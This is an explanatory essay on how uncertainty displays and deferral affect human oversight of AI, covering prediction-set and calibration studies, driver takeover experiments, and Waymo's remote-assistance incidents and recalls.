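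A doctor may have information that the model lacks. Suppose a model uses only a photograph of a mole and gives a calibrated 10% probability of melanoma, meaning that one in ten patients with such photographs has the disease. The doctor also asks whether the mole has changed recently. Among the 20% of patients who say yes, the probability is 40%, and among the rest it is 2.5%, which averages to 10% overall. If an urgent appointment is worthwhile above a probability of 20%, a doctor who relies only on the model's probability refers none of these patients, while one who also uses their answers refers 20% of them and finds 80% of the melanomas.

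The model's probability is accurate in this example, but the doctor has a different question to answer. An ideal display would combine the model's information with the doctor's. Hullman and colleagues point out that organisations have had few ways to find out whether their experts have information that the model lacks. Without such evidence, it is hard to tell whether a doctor who departs from the model is using valuable knowledge or making a mistake.

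Another difficulty is that prediction sets do not show how likely each answer in the set is, so people have to find their own way to use them. In interviews by Lu and colleagues, which Hullman and colleagues describe, clinicians proposed using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to pick out patients who should stay in hospital. These uses are sensible, since a doctor may care more about whether one dangerous condition is in the set than about which condition is most likely. But interviews cannot show whether patients would receive better care. Cresswell and colleagues say that sets could greatly benefit experts such as doctors, but they tested only members of the general public, and the benefit to experts remains to be shown.

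### Why calibrated confidence may not be the most useful kind

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou challenged the usual aim of calibrating a model's confidence. People often give advice the wrong weight, and displaying a distorted confidence value can compensate. Suppose someone switches to the model's answer only when its displayed confidence is above 80%. On questions where the model is right 75% of the time and the person 60%, displaying the true 75% leaves the person with their own answers and 60% accuracy, while inflating it to 85% raises their accuracy to 75%.

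This gain comes from steering the person. It would disappear if people learned the numbers were inflated and began to discount them. A false 85% would also mislead anyone who wanted to weigh the harms of different errors.

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez identified a separate problem that affects even people who use probabilities sensibly. A reasonable person becomes more willing to say "yes" when either their own initial confidence in that answer or the model's confidence rises. This leads to good decisions only if "yes" becomes more likely to be correct as either confidence rises. Calibration does not guarantee this condition, which the paper calls human alignment.

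For example, a doctor and a model each judge whether 500 patients have a disease, with a confidence of either 0.4 or 0.6 for each patient. The table shows how many patients in each group have it.

| | Model's confidence 0.4 | Model's confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence 0.4 | 30 of 200 | 90 of 100 |
| Doctor's confidence 0.6 | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The model and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 300 patients to whom the model gives 0.4, 120 have the disease, as do 120 of the 200 to whom it gives 0.6, and the same is true of the doctor. Yet only 30% of the patients to whom both give 0.6 are ill, perhaps because the same harmless mark on the scan misleads them both. If a rise in either confidence can never change the diagnosis from ill to healthy, the best policy is to diagnose the disease whenever at least one of them gives 0.6. This is right for 380 of the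 500 patients, or 76%. Treating the patients to whom both give 0.6 as healthy would raise this to 84%, but no doctor would think of doing so from the two numbers alone.

The remedy is to calibrate the model's confidence separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. When the doctor's confidence is 0.6, the display would show 0.9 for the patients in the left column and 0.3 for those in the right, and a doctor who followed it would reach 84%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the idea in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) with 703 people who played an online card game with help from a model. The help was more useful when the model's confidence was better aligned with the player's, and recalibrating the model's confidence this way improved both the alignment and the results.

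A simple card game is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be in a hospital. The method also requires people to state their own confidence before they see the model's, which takes time. The adjusted number already includes the person's opinion, so a doctor who saw 0.3 and raised it because the scan looked suspicious would be counting the same suspicion twice. People have less reason to depart from a display that accounts more fully for what they think.

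### Accuracy against the freedom to disagree

A designer can go further and stop people from choosing anything outside the prediction set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared this strict design with a lenient one that added the option "Other". Their 2,751 participants made 194,407 judgements about which of 16 categories a distorted photograph belonged to. People working alone were right 76% of the time and the model 85%. People were more accurate with the strict design than with the lenient one across all the useful settings for set size.

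Requiring people to choose from the set tends to produce more correct answers when the sets are usually right. Suppose the sets contain the true answer in 95% of cases. Letting people choose outside the set can help only in the other 5%. If they find the right answer in 40% of those, they gain 20 correct answers per thousand cases. But if they also abandon a correct answer in 3% of the cases where the set contains it, they lose about 28. With these figures, letting people leave the set increases accuracy only if they abandon correct answers in less than about 2% of the cases where the set is right.

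This calculation counts all errors equally. If the cases the sets miss are mostly rare and serious diseases, and each such error does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 20 rescued patients far outweigh the 28 extra mistakes. A hospital that chose the strict design for its higher accuracy would then do more harm, and a doctor who recognised one of these diseases could not enter it.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their strict design to aircraft systems that prevent a pilot from taking certain actions. The comparison is reasonable where engineers understand the forbidden actions well. But a prediction set forbids any option to which the model assigns a low probability in each case, and a person's disagreement is most valuable when those probabilities are wrong.

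Later work tries to limit this damage. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a case as harmed if the person would have been right without help but gets it wrong with the set. Their method lets a designer cap how often this happens, but they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. The cap rests on an assumption that nobody can verify, roughly that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter one. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) starts with the person's own set of possible answers and combines it with the model's, while limiting how often this does harm. People can then suggest an answer that the model missed, although the software still determines the final set.

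### Which experiments counted overrides?

Most of these researchers measured accuracy and said much less about disagreement.

| Experiment | What the researchers report about overrides |
|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, bus arrivals | Nothing |
| Cresswell and colleagues, three labelling tasks | How often people left the set, but not whether they were right to |
| Zhang and colleagues, photographs | How many people never left the model's suggestions |
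| Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, distorted photographs | How often people were right when the set was wrong |

On the emotion task in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants learned that the sets had a 92% chance of containing the answer, and they chose from the set 92% of the time. This match doesn't show that they rejected the set when it was wrong. In a thousand judgements, the set would lack the answer about 80 times, and someone who chose outside it at random 8% of the time would do so in only about six of those cases. There are also signs that people missed some of the model's errors. In the object task, the model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries and a few other things, and people with the sets tended to do worse on those than people with no help.

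Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez come closest to counting correct overrides. With the lenient design, people more often gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one than found the right answer outside the set. The researchers use this to explain why the strict design did better. But their count of wrong answers is too broad to measure harmful overrides, because it also includes people who picked a wrong label from the set, which the strict design would not have prevented.

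One group of photographs in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a cleaner estimate of how a wrong prediction affects people's answers, although they do not present it as one. The model's first choice was always wrong for the hard, corrupted images with sets of about 30 labels. People who saw that choice answered correctly 17% of the time, compared with 24% for people who saw no prediction. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap slightly, but the difference suggests that seeing the wrong choice led some people away from a correct answer, even though it came with a confidence score.

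*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) measures reliance more directly than earlier research, though without displays of uncertainty. It reports separately how often people followed an AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Of 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions, 24 were more accurate than the AI, meaning that they corrected more errors than they introduced. The share of people who outperformed the AI was about the same with neutral explanations, but lower with explanations written to be persuasive.

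## Do drivers take over better when the car shows its uncertainty?

People who supervise an automated car also have to decide when to overrule a machine, but they have only seconds to do it and may be looking at something else. The driver of a Level 3 car, unlike a Level 2 driver, is allowed to stop watching the road, for example to watch a film, but must take over when the car sends a takeover request. Researchers have tested whether drivers at both levels take over better if the car shows how unsure it is, so that they can look up before anything goes wrong.

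### Why drivers stop watching

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found in a simulator that drivers monitor automation less when they trust it more. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) points out that a highly reliable system justifies spending more time on other tasks, which makes the driver less likely to be watching when it fails. If a driver looks at the road for two seconds in every ten, a hazard that develops over three seconds will fall entirely between two glances half the time.

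Banning drivers from other activities may not help much. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, cite research suggesting that drivers would probably ignore a ban, and compare this with illegal phone use in ordinary cars.

Drivers also need time to take over. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, cite an average of 2.5 to 3 seconds from earlier research. A car at 70 mph covers 78 to 94 metres in that time. During those seconds, a driver who was watching a film has to find the hazard, work out what the other vehicles are doing and choose a response. An uncertainty display should let the driver do some of this before the takeover request.

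### A face, seven bars and a heartbeat

*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) reports an early simulator experiment in which people did other tasks while a highly automated car drove. For some of them, the instrument cluster showed a schematic uncertain face when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, these drivers had a longer time to collision than the others, meaning more time left before impact if the vehicles kept their current speed and direction. They also trusted the car more.

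Helldin and colleagues, also in 2013, used seven bars to show how well the car could cope. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers who had the bars looked away from the road for longer than those who didn't, but they took over faster. They also trusted the car less. Both displays helped drivers take over but had opposite effects on trust, so average trust is a poor guide to safety.

Kunze and colleagues tested whether drivers' trust rises and falls with the car's ability, using 34 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself on a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes, through four levels of fog, while the drivers searched for targets on a tablet. In one of the two conditions, an extra display showed a beating heart with a number beside it. The heart rate rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, and the screen flashed red at each increase.

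Drivers who were shown the heartbeat trusted the car less as the fog thickened, and the share of time they spent looking at the road was about 22 percentage points higher in thick fog than just before it. Trust and gaze did not change significantly among drivers who saw the same fog without the heartbeat.

At the end of the drive, in the thickest fog, the car approached a stopped vehicle while another was passing on the right. It issued a takeover request about 220 metres from the stopped vehicle, seven seconds before impact.

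| Average for each group | No display | Heartbeat | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the request to the driver's first action | 2.36 s | 2.09 s | No |
| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s | Yes |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² | Yes |

The drivers with the heartbeat signal did not react significantly faster, but they kept a larger safety margin and swerved less sharply. They were probably more aware of the traffic before the takeover request. When the researchers froze the simulator midway through the drive and asked about the surroundings, these drivers answered more questions correctly.

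The display also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it reported more effort and completed fewer searches, even in clear air. They disliked having to keep checking it, and it took up 12% of their gaze before the takeover request, some of which could have gone to the road. Gerber and colleagues suggest that people might switch off a display that interferes this much with what they are doing, and so lose its benefit.

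The experiment also favoured the display because the researchers set the heart rate directly from the visibility. The heart rate therefore always matched the fog and peaked when the car failed. A real car would have to estimate its own uncertainty and would sometimes get it wrong.

### Getting a driver to look up

Gerber and colleagues tried to make the display harder to ignore. They put 215 people in a simulated Level 3 car with an entertaining video projected in front of them, and divided them into four groups. One group had only the video. A second also had bars beside the video that grew and turned from green through yellow to red as the car became less certain. For a third group, the message "check environment" replaced the picture when uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. The fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

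The interruptions led people to start alternating between the video and the road, and this pattern was clearer when the bars had given them some warning. But people who had the bars without the interruptions monitored the road less well than people who had only the video. Gerber and colleagues measured gaze and ease of use, so we cannot tell from their results whether better monitoring would have prevented crashes.

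The bars may have done harm because they let people check on the car without checking the road. A driver who sees green at the edge of the video has a reason to keep watching the video. This would also explain why drivers with Helldin's bars looked away for longer. Those drivers still took over faster, so looking away more is not necessarily dangerous if the display is accurate.

Another approach is to signal through a sense that the driver isn't already using. In three experiments on Level 2 and Level 3 cars, NHTSA found that the most effective ways of handing over control included a non-visual signal. Those experiments tested requests and prompts, not continuous displays of uncertainty. Kunze's group later combined a light strip with a vibrating seat so that drivers could keep their eyes on the road.

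### When the car is confidently wrong

An uncertainty display can warn only of failures that raise the car's uncertainty estimate. If a detector misses a pedestrian completely, the car may show low uncertainty as it drives towards her. Prediction systems often underestimate uncertainty in unfamiliar scenes, so the display could fail to warn drivers where they most need it.

Suppose drivers without a display catch 80% of a car's failures. With a display, they catch 95% of the failures it signals in advance, but only 60% of the others, because they rely on it. If the display signals 40% of failures, drivers will catch 74% overall, which is fewer than they would catch without it. The display has to signal more than 57% of failures for drivers to catch more with it than without it.

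These percentages are invented, and the heartbeat experiment can't supply real ones because it had only one failure, which came when the display showed the highest uncertainty. A harder test would have included a failure in clear air, while the displayed heart was beating calmly at 50 beats per minute.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied silent failures, in which the car fails to respond properly to a hazard and gives no warning. The 48 drivers each supervised a simulated Level 2 car through six such failures. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. A quarter of the drivers had no display. The rest had an overlay on the windscreen view that showed coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line for the path it planned to take over the next three to five seconds, or both. During a failure, the hazard had no box,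 or the green line ran into it.

The overlay did not show uncertainty because the researchers left out confidence scores to avoid overloading drivers. But it could reveal a failure however confident the software was, because a driver who sees a pedestrian without a box can tell that the car has not detected the pedestrian. The driver has to be looking at the road to notice this, so the method suits a Level 2 car better than a Level 3 car whose driver is watching a film.

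The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness of the situation by 0.6 points, where the overall average was 5.2. None of the overlays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. A further analysis suggested that all three indirectly made a takeover more likely by raising awareness. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, so some might have given a higher rating because they had just braked in time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

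The experiment could also have missed a real benefit. With 12 drivers for each type of overlay, the researchers estimated only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Hazard visibility and time of day had clearer effects. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden at first, and 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

Even a "successful" takeover in this experiment might not have prevented a crash. The simulator paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s², so a takeover slightly later than average could count as successful even though the car would have hit the pedestrian.

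Boxes cannot alert a driver that the car has missed a pedestrian if the driver can't see the pedestrian either. A probability might help. If the software in the van example gave a 2% chance of someone stepping out, the car could highlight the van before anyone appeared. Wang and colleagues did not test such a display, although three of their six events began with a hidden hazard.

### Showing the path

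Some displays show the driver the car's planned path, and others show its uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to get into difficulty. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, combined the two in a pair of online studies. In one, 280 people watched a simulated drive in which paths became less certain further into the future. The researchers varied the paths' colour, transparency and shape, including a cone that widened with distance, and found that colour conveyed uncertainty best.

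In the other study, 238 people watched video from a real drive, with paths from working prediction and planning software drawn over it. Seeing the car's own planned path raised their trust, and seeing the predicted paths of other vehicles made them feel safer. Colley and colleagues argue that showing these predictions also helps people judge what the car has detected, since it can predict a path only for a vehicle it has detected.

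More trust is not always better. In the experiment on silent failures, drivers rated their trust after each event, when the car had just failed. Those who saw the planned path gave ratings 16 points higher than drivers with no overlay, and those who saw both the path and the boxes gave ratings 21 points higher. The average rating was 46. Colley and colleagues cite evidence that a transparent system can keep people's trust from falling after a malfunction. That may benefit the manufacturer, but a driver whose car has just failed to respond to a pedestrian should trust it less.

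The path might still help drivers take over. A green line running through a pedestrian is an obvious warning to anyone watching, and Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path on the windscreen improved takeovers after silent failures. But their own results suggest that adding information can cancel some of the benefit. Drivers who saw both the boxes and the path rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than drivers who saw only the boxes, perhaps because the view was cluttered.

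### Warnings that are usually false

Failures are much rarer on real roads than in these experiments. Suppose a car fails once in 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours of driving. If its display turns red before 95% of failures and also in 1% of ordinary minutes, the driver will get about a hundred false warnings for every real one. People tend to stop responding to an alarm that is usually false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Responding to every warning would still be sensible here, because looking up takes only a moment.

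Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false alarms but misses more failures. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) proposes two thresholds. The car issues a standard warning when there is a moderate probability that it will soon leave the conditions it was designed for, and a critical warning at a higher probability. It also estimates the driver's state from signs such as head position and blinking, then compares the expected utility of driving autonomously, handing over and making an emergency stop. Handing over to a driver who seems to be asleep would have low expected utility, even if the car was very uncertain about the road.

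With this design, the driver doesn't have to work out what a probability means for the next few seconds. Zhang and colleagues tested how well people do that. In their study, 54 people watched simulated drives on a monitor and pressed a key to make their decisions. A voice announced that the system was 60%, 90% or 99% accurate, and later gave advice on avoiding a collision, overtaking or choosing a route. People followed the advice more often when the stated accuracy was higher, but the percentage of the time they followed it was still lower than the stated accuracy.

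Whether this was a mistake depends on the consequences, which 315 other people had rated. By their average ratings, a driver should follow advice not to take avoiding action only if the system is more than about 79% accurate, so it was reasonable to ignore this advice at 60%. By the same ratings, participants should have followed the system's advice every time in all three tasks at 90% and 99%, so they relied on it too little.

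In a further experiment with 54 people, Zhang and colleagues fixed the accuracy at 90% and limited the time to decide. With very little time, people tended to choose the cautious option whatever the advice. With more than about 3.5 seconds, they came close to the best choices. A driver may therefore have time to use a probability when deciding whether to put down a phone, but not when choosing between braking and swerving at the last moment.

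People's sense of risk can also differ from the computed probability. A 1% chance of failure each minute sounds small, but over an hour it adds up to about 45% if the minutes are independent. Conversely, a driver may feel uneasy when the car makes an unexpected but safe turn. Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating uncertainty* that engineers' measures of uncertainty connect poorly with what people feel, which is often doubt about what the machine will do or what they should do themselves. They want the car to communicate both its intentions and its confidence. A percentage on the dashboard would show only its confidence, and Colley and colleagues cite a warning that people in cars easily misread percentages.

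### From simulators to real roads

None of these experiments tested an uncertainty display with drivers on a public road. Colley and colleagues came closest by using real footage and working software, but their participants watched online and could not take over. The drivers in the heartbeat experiment could take over, but the uncertainty they saw came from a fog setting in the simulator. An experiment that combined working software with the ability to take over would show how drivers respond to a real system's estimates, including its mistakes.

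A short simulator session also can't show how drivers respond once a display becomes familiar. Before the heartbeat experiment, drivers practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres, and the researchers reminded them that the car could fail. An owner who has driven for six months without a failure would probably be less alert. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep making the effort to monitor such a display over long periods if the car performed safely, and they cite research in which people who watched a display for a long time missed changes in it.

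A road trial would have to be large because failures are rare. To have a good chance of showing that a display raises the share of failures that drivers catch from 80% to 90%, researchers would need about 200 failures with the display and 200 without it. At one failure in 167 hours, that would take about 67,000 hours of driving. Drivers without the display would miss about 40 of their 200 failures.

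## Does asking for help when unsure keep driverless cars under human control?

A driverless taxi has no driver to alert, but it can send a question to a person elsewhere. Engineers call this deferral, which means that the system hands a decision to a person, usually because it is unsure. Deferral demands less of people than any other way of turning a machine's uncertainty into human control, because they decide only the hard cases. Its weakness is that the machine selects which cases they see.

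### When a question is worth its cost

A system should ask when the lowest expected loss it could achieve alone is greater than the cost of asking plus the expected loss from the person's own mistakes:

$$\min_a \sum_y p(y)\,L(a,y) \;>\; c + \sum_y p(y)\,L_h(y)$$

Here c is the cost of asking, and L_h(y) is the average loss from following the person's answer when the true outcome is y.

Suppose a car has stopped opposite a school bus and estimates a probability of 0.3 that the bus's red lights are flashing, which would make passing it illegal. The loss is 500 for passing a bus that is loading children, 10 for waiting needlessly, and 1 for asking remote staff. The staff overlook flashing lights 2% of the time, and 5% of the time they report flashing lights that aren't there.

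| Choice | Lights flashing (0.3) | Lights off (0.7) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 500 | 0 | 150 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Ask | 11 | 1.5 | 4.35 |

The car should ask, because with these losses asking is best whenever the probability is between about 0.003 and 0.44. Below that range the car should pass, and above it the car should wait, because a wrong answer from a person would then do more harm than the delay. The result also depends heavily on how accurate the staff are. If they overlooked flashing lights 4% of the time instead of 2%, the expected loss from asking would rise to 7.35 and the car would do better to wait.

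The relevant error rate is the staff's rate on the cases the car asks about, which may be much higher than their average. If glare hides the lights from the camera, it also hides them from anyone looking at the camera's images. In learned deferral, engineers try to allow for this by using records of both people's answers and the correct ones to train the component that decides when to ask, so that it can learn where people do better than the machine. Such a system might make a decision itself, even when unsure, because people tend to get that kind of case wrong.

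Robotics researchers have also used prediction sets to decide when a robot should ask for help. A team from Princeton University and Google DeepMind published one such method, KnowNo, in 2023. A language model proposes several next steps, conformal prediction removes the implausible ones, and the robot asks a person if more than one remains. For example, a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave can ask which bowl if there are a metal one and a plastic one on the counter. The engineers choose how often the set must contain a correct step, subject to the usual limits of conformal guarantees.

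A driverless car does not need probabilities to ask for help. Engineers could, for example, program it to ask at every traffic light that has gone dark. This rule would produce many unnecessary questions, but unlike a threshold on the software's own uncertainty, it would still work if the software were overconfident.

### Advice that the car can refuse

Much of the public information about how companies do this comes from an investigation by US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven of them in February 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can give a lorry information or advice but cannot drive it. If nobody answers a lorry's request for help, the lorry should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

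Waymo works much the same way. The car sends a question, a staff member answers it, and the car's software decides whether to use the answer. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get round an obstacle. Staff do not watch particular cars, so they have no chance to notice a mistake unless the car sends a question about it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

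The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an answer. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before anybody answers. It described a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. Waymo also said that a car may request help as an extra precaution even when it could confidently proceed, so a request does not always mean the car is unsure.

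Staff who can only answer questions have less power than a driver with a brake pedal. One Waymo tool goes further by letting a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Remote driving lets people override the car, but it also makes safety depend on a fast connection, which is Waymo's stated reason for avoiding it.

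### What the companies keep secret

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It also argued that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, since the cars resolve most of them without help. That objection is reasonable to a point, but Markey had also asked in what share of sessions human input changed the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that figure too.

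Waymo has said that its cars ask for help less often per mile than they used to. The cars may have become more capable, or engineers may have raised the level of doubt at which a car asks or removed a rule that made it ask. The companies have not published what triggers a request, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, or whether the cars use a calibrated probability at all.

The staffing figures set only a loose upper limit on how often the cars ask for help. Waymo's fleet was driving about four million miles a week in February 2026, or roughly 340 miles each hour for every staff member on duty. If each question took 30 seconds, the staff could answer at most one question for every three miles, but the true rate could be a small fraction of that.

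Even an exact count of questions would leave out the decisions that the car should have asked about but didn't. Suppose a fleet would make 1,000 mistakes without help, asks about 600 of them, and gets the right answer 95% of the time. Staff then prevent 570 mistakes. Training that raised staff accuracy to 99% would prevent 24 more, while software that asked about 700 of the mistakes would prevent 95 more. Software that asks more often will also send staff more questions about cases the car would have handled correctly.

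### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that this worked without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests started arriving much faster than usual and the replies slowed down. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its taxi service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

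Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stop from which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, at most 63, including some where it had parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cars that the emergency services had moved themselves.

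These 1,593 stops include cars that were stuck in traffic or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and not all were at dark signals, so the total does not show how often an unanswered question blocked a junction. Waymo also points out that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can always be sure that the car needed the help it received. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings.

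Cars can send questions faster than staff can answer them. Suppose all 70 people on duty are free to help San Francisco and take 30 seconds per question. Together they can answer 140 questions a minute. If 829 cars each send a question every five minutes, the staff receive about 166 a minute. This example is only illustrative, because both rates are invented, the staffing figure comes from two months later, and the 829 cars were probably not all on the road at once.

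The backlog grows by 26 questions a minute at first, then levels off because a car waiting for a reply sends no new questions. The table shows the size at which it levels off, assuming that each car drives for a fixed time after a reply before sending another question, and ignoring random bunching of questions.

| Driving time between questions | Average time to get a reply | Cars waiting at any moment |
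|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 39 |
| 5 minutes | 55 seconds | 129 |
| 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes 25 seconds | 479 |

The delay grows by less than half a minute from the first row to the second, then nearly quadruples in the third, where more than half of the cars end up stopped. To keep up in the third case, Waymo would need about 138 people, roughly twice as many as it had, and they would have little to do on an ordinary day.

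The deferral rule can account for this only if the penalty for asking includes the length of the queue. If the penalty of 1 in the school bus example represents a 30-second wait, a wait of nearly three and a half minutes has a penalty of almost 7, which makes asking worse than deciding alone. With a fixed penalty, a car will keep asking at every junction, like the hundreds of others around it, instead of asking only at the junctions that are hardest for it.

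Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered several explanations before Waymo gave its own. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communications, or the cars might have been rejecting everything the staff suggested. He also suspected a poor system for sorting and assigning questions, a problem he has seen elsewhere in the industry. Waymo's account supports the idea of an overload, but it does not show whether poor sorting made the delays worse. The order of the replies mattered because some of the stranded cars were blocking others, and answering the car at the front first could free the ones behind it.

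Smith, who writes about the law of automated driving, also thinks a car arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4, if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane until someone helps it, in a way a human driver would not. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose their connection to the staff. It says the problem in San Francisco was that replies came late, and some cars waited for them where they were.

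Waymo responded by reducing the number of questions. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context, so they need fewer confirmations. It has also set up an internal alert for surges in questions about dark signals, so managers can step in sooner.

Probabilities help explain why knowing about a power cut could replace so many questions. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 1,000 is dark, and that the car's cameras mistake one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one. When the car detects a dark signal, the chance that it really is dark is only about 50%, so asking someone makes sense. In an area where a power cut has put out 90% of the signals, that chance rises to more than 99.9%. Waymo has not said that its software makes this calculation, and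 it could get a similar effect with a rule that turns the checks off during a blackout.

Either way, people now check fewer of the cars' individual decisions. By Waymo's account, the cars handled most dark signals correctly and the staff were mainly confirming what the software had already worked out, so dropping those checks gives up little useful control. If an employee marks the affected region, one well-informed human decision replaces hundreds of small ones, but a mistake in that decision would affect every car in the region at once.

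### The school bus in Austin

A few weeks after staff in San Francisco could not answer quickly enough, a car in Austin, Texas, got a prompt but wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Just before 8 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a five-lane road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

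Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car then asked remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before an employee in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another car followed it. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB is still investigating.

Until the employee replied, deferral had worked as its designers would want. The car had stopped, picked out the fact that mattered, and asked a person about it. It had also behaved better than the five human drivers who passed the bus. But its question combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so the car could not tell from a "No" which one the employee doubted.

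Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the employee had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, but this employee was in Michigan, so a foreign licence is an unlikely explanation. The NTSB has not yet said what the employee could see.

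A car can easily reject advice that conflicts with something it has measured, such as a path that would take it into a cyclist. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer about something it cannot judge for itself. With the invented figures from the earlier example, a car that starts with a probability of 0.3 that the lights are flashing will lower it to about 0.009 after a "No". Passing then has an expected loss of 4.5 and waiting one of 9.9, so the car passes. If it had started at 0.9, the probability would still be 0.16 after the same reply, and the car would wait. But under the deferral rule, that car would have waited without asking. A car that asks only when it is unsure will therefore tend to follow the answer, even when the answer is wrong.

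Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months by then. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted in December, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then set off again before it had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. All the affected cars had received new software by the time of that filing, a month before the incident on 12 January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, since most of the violations came after it. There are no public figures for how many violations followed a wrong answer from a person and how many happened without the car asking for help. Those figures would help show how far the problem calls for better staff or better questions, and how far it calls for better software.

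### Closed lanes and raised hands

Waymo filed two more recalls in November 2026. One addresses cars entering closed motorway lanes and continuing to drive in them. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. The recall applies to 4,488 cars. Waymo had no permanent remedy when it filed, and it had already stopped driving on motorways nationwide after California banned its cars from the state's motorways.

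The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but the officer was then briefly obstructed. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

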